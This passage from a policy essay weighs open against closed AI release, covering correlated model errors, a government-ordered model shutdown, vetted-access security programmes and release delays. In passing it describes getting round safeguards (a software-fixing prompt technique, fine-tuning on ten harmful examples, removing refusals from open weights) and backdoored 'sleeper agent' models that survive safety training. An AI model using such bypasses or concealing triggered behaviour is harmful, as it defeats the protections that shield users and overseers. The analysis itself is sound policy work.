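A value of 1 means the systems fail together as often as they would if their failures were independent. In the ten-service example, the value for a shared model is 0.01 / 10^-20, or 10^18.

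Real models are somewhere between these extremes, but even a small common cause greatly raises the chance that all the services fail together. Suppose each service has a 1% chance of failing, and 0.1 percentage points of that come from something that would stop all ten, such as a fault at a cloud company they all use. The chance that all ten fail is then about 0.1%, which is a tenth of the figure for a fully shared model and 10^17 times the figure for independent ones.

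### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies have much in common. Developers train them on overlapping text from the internet, use similar methods and run them on similar chips, often in the same data centres. Some also train new models on the output of older ones.

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when from different companies, which suggests the problem may grow as models improve.

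The same holds for predictions about the world. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Asking all three models is therefore only slightly better than asking one.

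Comparing models in pairs can still understate the risk of all models failing at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs would predict. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have been right on those problems. The estimate depends on 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Some of these problems may also have been extremely hard or had an error in the answer key, in which case the models failed together without sharing a fault.

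Chen's models included open ones such as GLM and DeepSeek, so openness evidently doesn't make a model's errors independent. These studies also measure wrong answers, not outages. Two companies' models may misjudge the same loan application and still be very unlikely to go offline on the same day. Shared mistakes could endanger a society if, for example, every bank's model overlooked the same financial risk, but none of the studies tested anything on that scale.

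The studies do show harm to individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that gap may be due to poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, rather than to shared mistakes.

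Using the same algorithm can also make decisions worse overall even when the algorithm doesn't fail. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm must hire the next person on the same list, which contains the same mistakes, whereas its own recruiter would have ranked the candidates independently.

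Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would get better hires on average if they both used recruiters. A nearly perfect algorithm would avoid this loss because its second choice would be the second-best candidate. Better models could therefore reduce this harm, but they could also make common-mode failures more serious because more organisations would rely on them.

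However, sharing a model doesn't always make systems fail together. Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than systems trained on different records from the same source. But image classifiers that started from a shared model had fewer joint failures than those trained from scratch. How developers adapted the model also mattered. Ten companies that build on one provider's model may therefore be less alike than the ten-service example assumes.

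A shared model can also have benefits. One provider can test it more thoroughly than ten small companies could test ten models, and when the provider fixes a fault, everyone gets the fix. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Peng and Garg's finding that monoculture can help job applicants find suitable matches, though it makes results more variable for those at high risk of rejection. In the ten-service example, if better testing cut the shared model's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, expected harm would fall from 1 to 0.1, slightly less than with ten independent models. On this measure, a shared model is acceptable only if it fails about a tenth as often as each independent model.

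### Losing a model by government order

The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest real case of many users losing the same model at once. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the models went offline because of a letter from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic examined a demonstration and found that it had uncovered a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its account is right, hundreds of millions of people lost access because of a small risk.

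The government also influenced who regained access to the models. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a group of US organisations regained Mythos 5 first, with separate government approval. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. It is unclear what, if anything, this work changed in the model. A hospital in another country might reasonably wonder whose interests its AI would serve in a dispute with the United States.

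A second provider would have protected most customers in June, and Anthropic's other models kept working. But a government can restrict several providers at once. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic may have different models, staff and data centres, but the US government can restrict both, so their failures are not independent for customers outside the US.

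Future orders could be more selective. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A provider with such checks could have kept serving Americans in June. That would have reduced the disruption but also made it politically easier for the government to cut off everyone else.

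The June shutdown lasted less than three weeks and caused no known catastrophe. It is good evidence that one decision can suddenly remove a model from all its users, but only weak evidence that this would endanger a society today. The danger will depend on how many hospitals, power companies and armies come to rely on a few models without a substitute ready.

### Theft and accidents inside a provider

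Someone who steals a closed model's weights is as free of the provider's control as someone who downloads an open model. Bengio and colleagues raised this danger, and Anthropic and OpenAI said in their December statement on cryptography that they had tightened security around their most capable models.

Theft is worse than open release in one respect. When a developer publishes a model, defenders get it on the same day as attackers and usually know what it can do. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model may be the only attacker with its capabilities, and the victims may not know the service has them. Theft is less dangerous in another respect, because one spy agency has the model instead of it being available to every criminal, but that advantage disappears if the thief publishes or sells the weights.

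Having fewer providers should make theft less likely overall. Suppose each company with a frontier model has a 2% chance of losing it to thieves in a given year. With ten such companies, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%,

and with two companies it is 4%. The 2% is invented, and thieves might simply try harder if they had only two targets. But a few rich companies can also afford better security than many small ones, so in this case concentration probably moves the risk to fewer places and lowers the total. Compared with publishing the weights, which gives everyone a copy, closed release is clearly the better protection against theft.

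A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the original's answers. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing this with Claude. Better data-centre security doesn't prevent this, but a provider can watch for suspicious accounts.

Accidents can happen before anyone outside the company developing a model has used it. Developers need to find out how dangerous a new model could be, so they may test it with its safeguards turned off. OpenAI (2026) itself reported that the July attack on Hugging Face began with such a test.

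Such accidents are a danger of building powerful models, whether open or closed. A developer that intends to publish its weights also has to test them first, and could make the same mistake. After an accident, a developer that keeps its model closed can retire it before anyone else has a copy. Closed release can also make an accident easier to hide if the public has no other way to learn what happened inside the company.

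### Whether a few firms are easier to control

The best reply to these worries is that governments can supervise a few large companies much more easily than millions of people with downloaded models. Inspectors can visit OpenAI's offices, courts can order the company to hand over documents, and victims can sue it, as several US states have done. Nobody can inspect every computer that might be running an altered copy of an open model.

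US lawmakers have begun to use this advantage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report wrongdoing and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

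In September 2026, leading AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

These measures address some dangers better than others. Whistleblower protection could help expose a secret loyalty, since at least a few employees might notice it. Quick reporting makes accidents harder to hide. But none of them gives customers a second supplier when a shared model fails. The penalties are also small. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company it covers. The accord is voluntary, so a company planning to seize power could ignore it.

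The advantage also comes partly from the companies' size rather than from closed access. Nvidia, which publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, is among the six companies that agreed to audits. A government can inspect a large open developer, like a closed one, before it releases a model. The government loses control only after release, when other people have copies. Governments outside China also have little power over the Chinese companies that publish most of the capable open models, but closed release by American companies would not change that.

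Supervision can itself concentrate power. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes, would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems. This could stop a dangerous model quickly, but a mistaken order, or a hacker who got control of the switch, could also disrupt every service that depended on the model.

Supervision works worst when the government is the danger. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as well as company leaders, and a president who wanted to misuse AI would find it easier to pressure three companies than thirty. The June directive, though not a coup, shows how little the government needed to do to make a provider obey. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours.

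Anthropic proposes that governments be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would let courts and legislators check the officials who order a model blocked. The independent audits in Illinois would also help, because the auditors would be part of neither the company nor the federal government. Without such checks, having only a few providers makes it easier for a good government to prevent a catastrophe, but also easier for a bad government to cause one.

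## Does publishing weights reduce the danger to society?

Even if closed access gives a few companies dangerous power, publishing weights may not take much of it away. Let *C* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe through concentrated power when the best models are all closed, and let *r* be the share of that chance that open weights remove. Then *P*, the benefit that defenders of openness rely on, is

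*P* = *r* × *C*.

If *C* were 0.5% and *r* were a fifth, *P* would be 0.1%, about the same as Greenblatt's estimate of the yearly chance of an extra pandemic, so openness would gain society nothing. Nobody has measured *r*, which depends on whether the people who get the weights can use them to restrain whoever has the most powerful AI.

### Competition among applications and among developers

Open weights clearly help companies that build products on other people's models. Training Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million in computing alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues. A small firm that makes a legal assistant or tutoring program can avoid that cost by downloading a model, so open release probably increases competition among such applications. Its effect on competition among companies that train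 models is much less certain.

Open models seem to take customers from closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace where the balance between the two shifts with their relative prices and abilities, as it would if buyers treated them as substitutes. But releasing a model can also strengthen a company that is already large. If many developers build on its model, the company can put their improvements into its own products for free and hire people who already know its tools. Widder, West and Whittaker, who criticise how large companies use openness, describe developers building systems that, "like Lego, snap into place" with the company's own (quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, 2025).

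In early 2025 Meta's Llama looked likely to become a standard of this kind. But by August, developers had shared 160,000 derivatives (altered versions) of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) suggests a reason: public resources that make one open model easier to adapt can also make it easier to switch to a rival's. An open standard may therefore be fairly easy to displace, but replacing one very large company with another does little to spread power.

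### Chips, data and the newest models

Weights are useless without computers to run them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each part of the AI supply chain is, using an index that antitrust authorities rely on. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares, in per cent:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. The last column of the table divides 10,000 by the index to give the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800.

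| Part of the supply chain | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu concludes that the debate about AI monopolies focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry, but this depends on whose use is counted. By web traffic, the three leading chatbots alone give a concentration index of at least 3,600, twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The finding about hardware is stronger. A single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and being able to download a model does not remove the dependence on that company.

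The weights of Llama 3.1 405B fit on a USB stick, but the chips to run a large model are expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. At half a byte each, they fill 1,400 gigabytes, so holding them in memory alone takes ten Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each. A company with 100,000 of those chips could run 10,000 copies of the model, while a citizens' group that could afford only ten would have one ten-thousandth of the AI labour, despite having the same weights.

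People who download a model also can't build its successor, because most developers keep their training data private. American companies usually keep their best models private too. In August 2025, AI Frontiers described an unspoken consensus among them to publish models behind the frontier and keep frontier models closed. OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, which was better and closed. Meta, which had championed open models, suggested that it might put its future "superintelligence" models behind a paywall. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) uses the term "infrastructural power" for control over what becomes open, when, and on what conditions. A company keeps all of this power when it publishes the weights of an older model.

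Even the distribution of open models has become more concentrated. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has acquired Hugging Face, as Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation mentions in Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. Nvidia also backed the July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which more than 150 companies signed. Its interest in openness may be sincere, but it is also commercial, since everyone who runs a model privately needs chips.

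*Keep the Future Human* (2023) cites free software as a discouraging precedent for the hope that publishing weights will spread power. Free operating systems have existed for decades, yet Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market. Free software does run much of the internet, but a few of the many companies that used it became enormously powerful. Wide use of open models is therefore poor evidence that power has spread.

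Open weights could still help people resist if one company's leaders used a private model to take over a state. Those resisting would need published models nearly as capable as the private one and enough chips to run them at scale. Rival companies and large governments have the chips, but ordinary citizens would have to rely on those institutions to act for them.

### Dependence on whoever publishes

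Most of the leading open models come from the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Amazon, with Ergo, and the French company Mistral are among the few serious Western competitors. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of research papers on language models, found that Chinese model families accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use, and Qwen alone for nearly half of all open-weight use. OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared in 0.7% of papers. If these were market shares, Qwen's alone would push the HHI, a measure of market concentration, above 1,800.

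The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that open weights help China offset its shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise their products for. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a strategy of giving away the weights, selling products and services around them, and profiting from the customers' dependence, and compares it to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment.

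The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) draws the same comparison in an investigation of Chinese models in the US economy. Small American phone carriers bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap and worked, and replacing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. The committee found that businesses already use Chinese open models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The comparison exaggerates the problem in one way, because a downloaded model keeps working without its maker, unlike a phone network, which needs parts and updates from its supplier. Dependence is more likely to come from the cloud service or support contract that a customer buys with the model.

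Many governments may reasonably prefer open weights to depending on a closed American model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the European worry that a government can't inspect the weights of a foreign closed model or audit its behaviour, and that the vendor can withdraw access at will. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June gave governments a concrete reason for this worry. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised its access as borderless. A day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Qwen.

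But China may restrict its models too. In July the Chinese commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options included barring public release, according to CNAS. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). So the proposal is far from a ban. Vivek Chilukuri, who wrote CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, sees it as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered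 system in which basic models are free, frontier models undergo security review, and the most sensitive ones stay in China.

The draft is awkward for countries that use open models to protect their independence. It covers the deployment of restricted models on foreign computers, where nobody in China could switch them off, but leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through apps and APIs, even though a provider can cut off that access.

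Countries can keep the weights they already have, which protects them well against a sudden loss of access like the one in June. That protection weakens as the model ages. Open weights give a government time to prepare, perhaps a year or two, but if it can't train a successor or pay someone at home to do it, it will eventually depend on a foreign decision again.

### Activists and the states they oppose

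Gladstein worries less about AI companies than about authoritarian governments. An activist who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends her plans to a company. Her government can ask the company for them, and a spy or a disloyal employee can steal them. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which many people under authoritarian rule don't have. If she runs an open model on her own laptop, she doesn't have to send her plans to a company or have a credit card.

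The Human Rights Foundation has worked with dozens of activists on AI tools over the past year. Gladstein has seen activists use AI agents to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. These projects are better evidence of what AI can do for activists than of what open weights add. Gladstein concedes that running models locally is still at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone can't power the agents activists need. Activists with good laptops are better off, but police who seize a laptop may find everything on it.

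Governments and their contractors can download the same models, as the builder of the surveillance platform in Mali presumably did. How much a government gains depends on what AI it could get without them. China trains its own advanced AI, so published weights add little to its surveillance, but a Chinese dissident may have no other private way to use AI. A poorer government with no AI industry gains far more, and unlike its opponents, it can combine the model with phone records and a police force. Open weights are therefore most likely to help citizens against governments that, like China's, already have advanced AI of their own.

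### Research on making AI safe

Outside researchers with ordinary access to a closed model can ask it questions and study the answers. With the weights, they could also examine its internal calculations, alter them to see which ones cause a behaviour, and retrain the model in ways the provider forbids. They could also be sure of repeating an experiment on the same model a year later, when the provider may have changed or retired the closed version.

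Researchers use open models heavily. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, 44% of the 2026 papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one, and 87.2% of those that used several families included at least one open-weight family. These figures cover language-model research in general, and many of the papers may not have needed the weights. But having many open models can also help researchers. In 2025 Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models, which would have been difficult if only a few companies' products had been available.

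Some of this research deals with problems that openness creates. Casper and colleagues' 2026 review, for example, covers attempts to build safeguards that still work after users alter a model. Researchers need weights to test such safeguards, but the safeguards would matter less if developers published fewer dangerous models.

It is also unclear how much safety research needs the largest open models. The *International AI Safety Report* found in 2025 that methods for understanding a model's internal workings were unreliable, and that researchers could not yet use them dependably to edit its behaviour. Some of the most informative experiments used closed models and did not require anyone to publish a frontier model. The report describes how outsiders could undo GPT-3.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service. Hubinger and colleagues trained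 the deceptive models they studied in *Sleeper Agents*.

Most safety research would do more to keep AI under human control than to restrain the people who own it, so it adds little to *P*. The main exception is research that looks for secret loyalties in AI models. Greenblatt counts the rest as a separate benefit, and a large one if he is right about the danger of an AI takeover.

### Many products built on one model

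Open release can also cause common-mode failures, in which many models share the same flaw. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* reports that Hugging Face had counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen by August 2026. These all descend from one company's models, and a flaw in an original, such as a bias or a weakness that lets attackers manipulate the model, can pass to every version built on it.

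These failures differ from those of a closed model. Users of an open model share its weights but not a provider's servers or owner, so their copies won't all go offline together, but a flaw in the weights is harder to remove. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a faulty open model. The developer publishes a corrected version, and each month half of those still using the old one switch. After six months,

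10,000 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 156

organisations still have the flaw, whereas a closed provider could have fixed it for everyone in a day. An attacker with the weights can also look for the flaw in private and then use it against every product that contains it.

More people can look for flaws in an open model. AI Frontiers argues that auditors and regulators can use the weights to find hidden faults before anyone relies on the model. The House Homeland Security Committee warns, however, that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Testers with the weights can still miss a hidden trigger, but they have more ways to look for one than testers without them.

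Adapting a shared model offers only partial protection. Bommasani and colleagues found that image classifiers adapted from a shared model failed together less often than those trained from scratch, so adaptation may reduce ordinary shared mistakes. Hidden behaviour may be harder to remove, since the planted flaws in *Sleeper Agents* survived standard safety training. A hospital that can switch between models from Alibaba, Amazon and Mistral is probably better protected than one that can choose only among 150,000 versions of Qwen, although models from different companies also share many mistakes.

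### Whether openness speeds up the race

Publishing weights may also change how quickly and carefully companies build their next models. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, based *How Does Access Impact Risk?* on six months of expert meetings, interviews and a survey. The paper assumes that competition among developers is winner-takes-all, and concludes that the highest levels of access increase the risk of a "race to the bottom", in which developers cut corners to keep up with one another.

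Training a leading model is very expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, so the company with the best model can quickly take most of the market. Open weights help more competitors get close to the leader, because a newcomer can start from a published model. If the leading company wants to spend three months on safety tests and its nearest rival is six months behind, it can finish the tests and still launch first. If open weights have helped a rival get within two months, it will lose its lead by finishing them.

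The *International AI Safety Report* gives early commercial aviation as an example of a race to the bottom, in which some airlines with expensive aircraft and thin profits skimped on safety. It found no direct studies of safety spending in the AI market, so the case for such a race in AI still rests on economic theory and examples from other industries.

Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, argued in July 2026 that open models slow progress. The most plausible mechanism is that they reduce the profits that pay for new models. Anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it, and closed providers have to charge less as well. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a model that will be obsolete in a year. It earns $1.5 billion a month until an open model catches up and $0.5 billion a month after that. If the open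 model takes eight months to arrive, the company earns

8 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.5 = $14 billion.

If it takes four months, the company earns $10 billion and only breaks even. Investors would then be reluctant to pay for a bigger model.

Competition from open models wouldn't slow every developer equally. Nvidia can recover the cost of an open model by selling chips, and the House Homeland Security Committee reports that state policy and capital support China's open releases. Open competition could therefore hold back OpenAI and Anthropic, which need to sell access, more than the developers that publish their weights.

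Open models also weaken IST's assumption that the winner takes everything, because the winner would soon face a free model that is nearly as good. Companies may still be tempted to rush. In the example, launching three months late costs the company $4.5 billion whether the open model arrives after four months or eight, and a company that was only going to break even would find that loss harder to afford. So open models might slow the industry down but still leave it less careful.

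### Many holders of powerful AI

Eiras and colleagues hope that many holders of AGI would keep one another in check. More holders also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of *n* holders has an independent yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each holder of the weights has a 0.1% chance (*p*) of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total yearly risk is 0.3% with three holders and 26% with 300. To bring the risk back to 0.3%, deterrence would have to make each of the 300 about a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

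Fear of retaliation is probably part of the reason no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and hit back, and if the attacker has something to lose. A company or government that tried to seize power with AI would be easy to identify and would have a great deal to lose, so opponents with comparable AI might well deter it. Investigators might never identify a small group that secretly released a pathogen, however, especially if no AI provider had records of its work.

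When deterrence fails, the outcome depends on whether attack or defence is easier. If AI lets defenders repair software faster than attackers can break into it, society can tolerate many hostile people having the model. AI Frontiers also predicts that people outside the AI industry will help, such as banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control the ingredients for weapons. Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because one success could start a pandemic before anyone had a vaccine.

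Anthropic has argued in its position on open weights that openness is irrelevant to one of the worst dangers, an authoritarian state using AI to gain permanent military superiority. It thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, but the point is sound within limits. Published weights can't expose a secret model, and the United States has its own powerful AI to oppose it. Smaller countries, which have no such AI, would have more to gain from open weights.

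The uneven distribution of chips also makes it harder for groups with the same weights to restrain one another. A single copy of a model might be enough to help someone make a pathogen, but a group trying to restrain a company that runs 10,000 copies would need enough chips to run thousands of its own. Publishing weights therefore spreads the ability to cause some disasters more widely than the ability to stop a seizure of power.

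## Can release between open and closed lower both risks?

A release method between open and closed would lower both risks if it kept dangerous abilities from attackers and still let people outside a few companies use and check the best AI. Developers have tried limiting access to approved users, delaying publication, and removing dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it. Others have proposed basing how openly a model is released on how dangerous tests show it to be, or giving independent institutions access to closed models.

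### Approved users for the strongest model

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists the launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access.

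In June Anthropic added about 150 more partners from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way makes sense if the aim is to prevent a societal catastrophe, but it leaves out nearly everyone else. In the same announcement, Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and the project's roughly 200 members are at most one in a thousand of them.

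On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but a weaker model answered instead when a user asked about certain topics, such as hacking. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave it to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The public therefore got most of what the best model could do, far more than it got from Mythos Preview. Anthropic continued the split in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, whose approved partners work in areas like cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

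Anthropic can also repair the barrier between the two products because both are closed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned after the US order in June with a new filter that blocked the technique that prompted the order in over 99% of cases.

In October Anthropic combined Glasswing with a second programme, which had given vetted security teams its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. The combined programme has three tiers. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) describes who can join each:

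- The Defense tier covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing malware. Maintainers of open-source software can apply, as can researchers with a record of reporting flaws.
- The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on a client's systems, and only organisations can apply.
- The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

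In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for a user outside the programme, 46 for a user in the Defense tier and none for a user in the Red Team tier. In the Red Team tier, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. So the safeguards work, at least against people who don't try to get round them. But a volunteer who maintains free software can't get the same access as a security company. How much this matters depends on whether maintainers need help with the blocked tasks.

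### What the approved users found and fixed

Giving a few organisations access to a model can protect many people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The fixes benefit everyone who updates the browser. One partner bank also used the model to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, so vetted access can prevent some harm to individual customers too.

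By October the totals were much larger. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Outsiders can't check most of the data, which Reuters notes came from a survey of a limited number of partners.

They can check the open-source part, where the results are less impressive. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found little improvement by November. It counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, with 217 marked as fixed. In two months the record had grown by nearly 12,000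 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

These figures probably make the programme look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the record leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the official catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the record. Attackers are known to have used only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers, but fixes that arrived in time could also explain it.

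The security expert Bruce Schneier is more troubled by the secrecy. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls it a big problem that Anthropic withholds details and asks the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them helps attackers, but that doesn't justify secrecy about how it chooses members. Several of the launch partners were already among the most powerful companies in the world, and they used the model before anyone else. A smaller competitor that Anthropic left out could only ask again. Vetted access therefore reduces misuse partly by giving one company, and increasingly one government, more say over who can defend themselves.

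It also stops working once attackers have a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close in some respects.

### A two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after security tests. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also planned to audit selected open-source projects, much as Anthropic had done.

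The best reason for a delay is that the developer can still decide against publishing the model. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests. It later published the model, so nobody knows what test result would have stopped the release. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions without the safeguards have appeared since.

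As a head start for defenders, two weeks is too short. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to fix on average. By convention, researchers then wait around 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. The whole process takes

14 + 45 = 59 days.

If Z.ai's partners had found a flaw on the first day, the fix would have been ready at about the time attackers got the weights, leaving users no time to install it first. Two weeks lengthens the defenders' window by only 7% to 12% when added to a capability lag of four to seven months.

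The delay was also incomplete. Customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service, though Z.ai could monitor their use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still withholding the full model's weights.

Z.ai used some of the time to strengthen its safeguards. It screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, and promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It could enforce all of this on its own service, but only the trained refusals were built into the released weights, and users can remove them.

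A two-week delay deprives the public of very little, because everyone gets the same model afterwards, so it appeals to developers who care about openness. A delay meant to allow time for repairs as well as testing has to last at least two months. It will achieve much less if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

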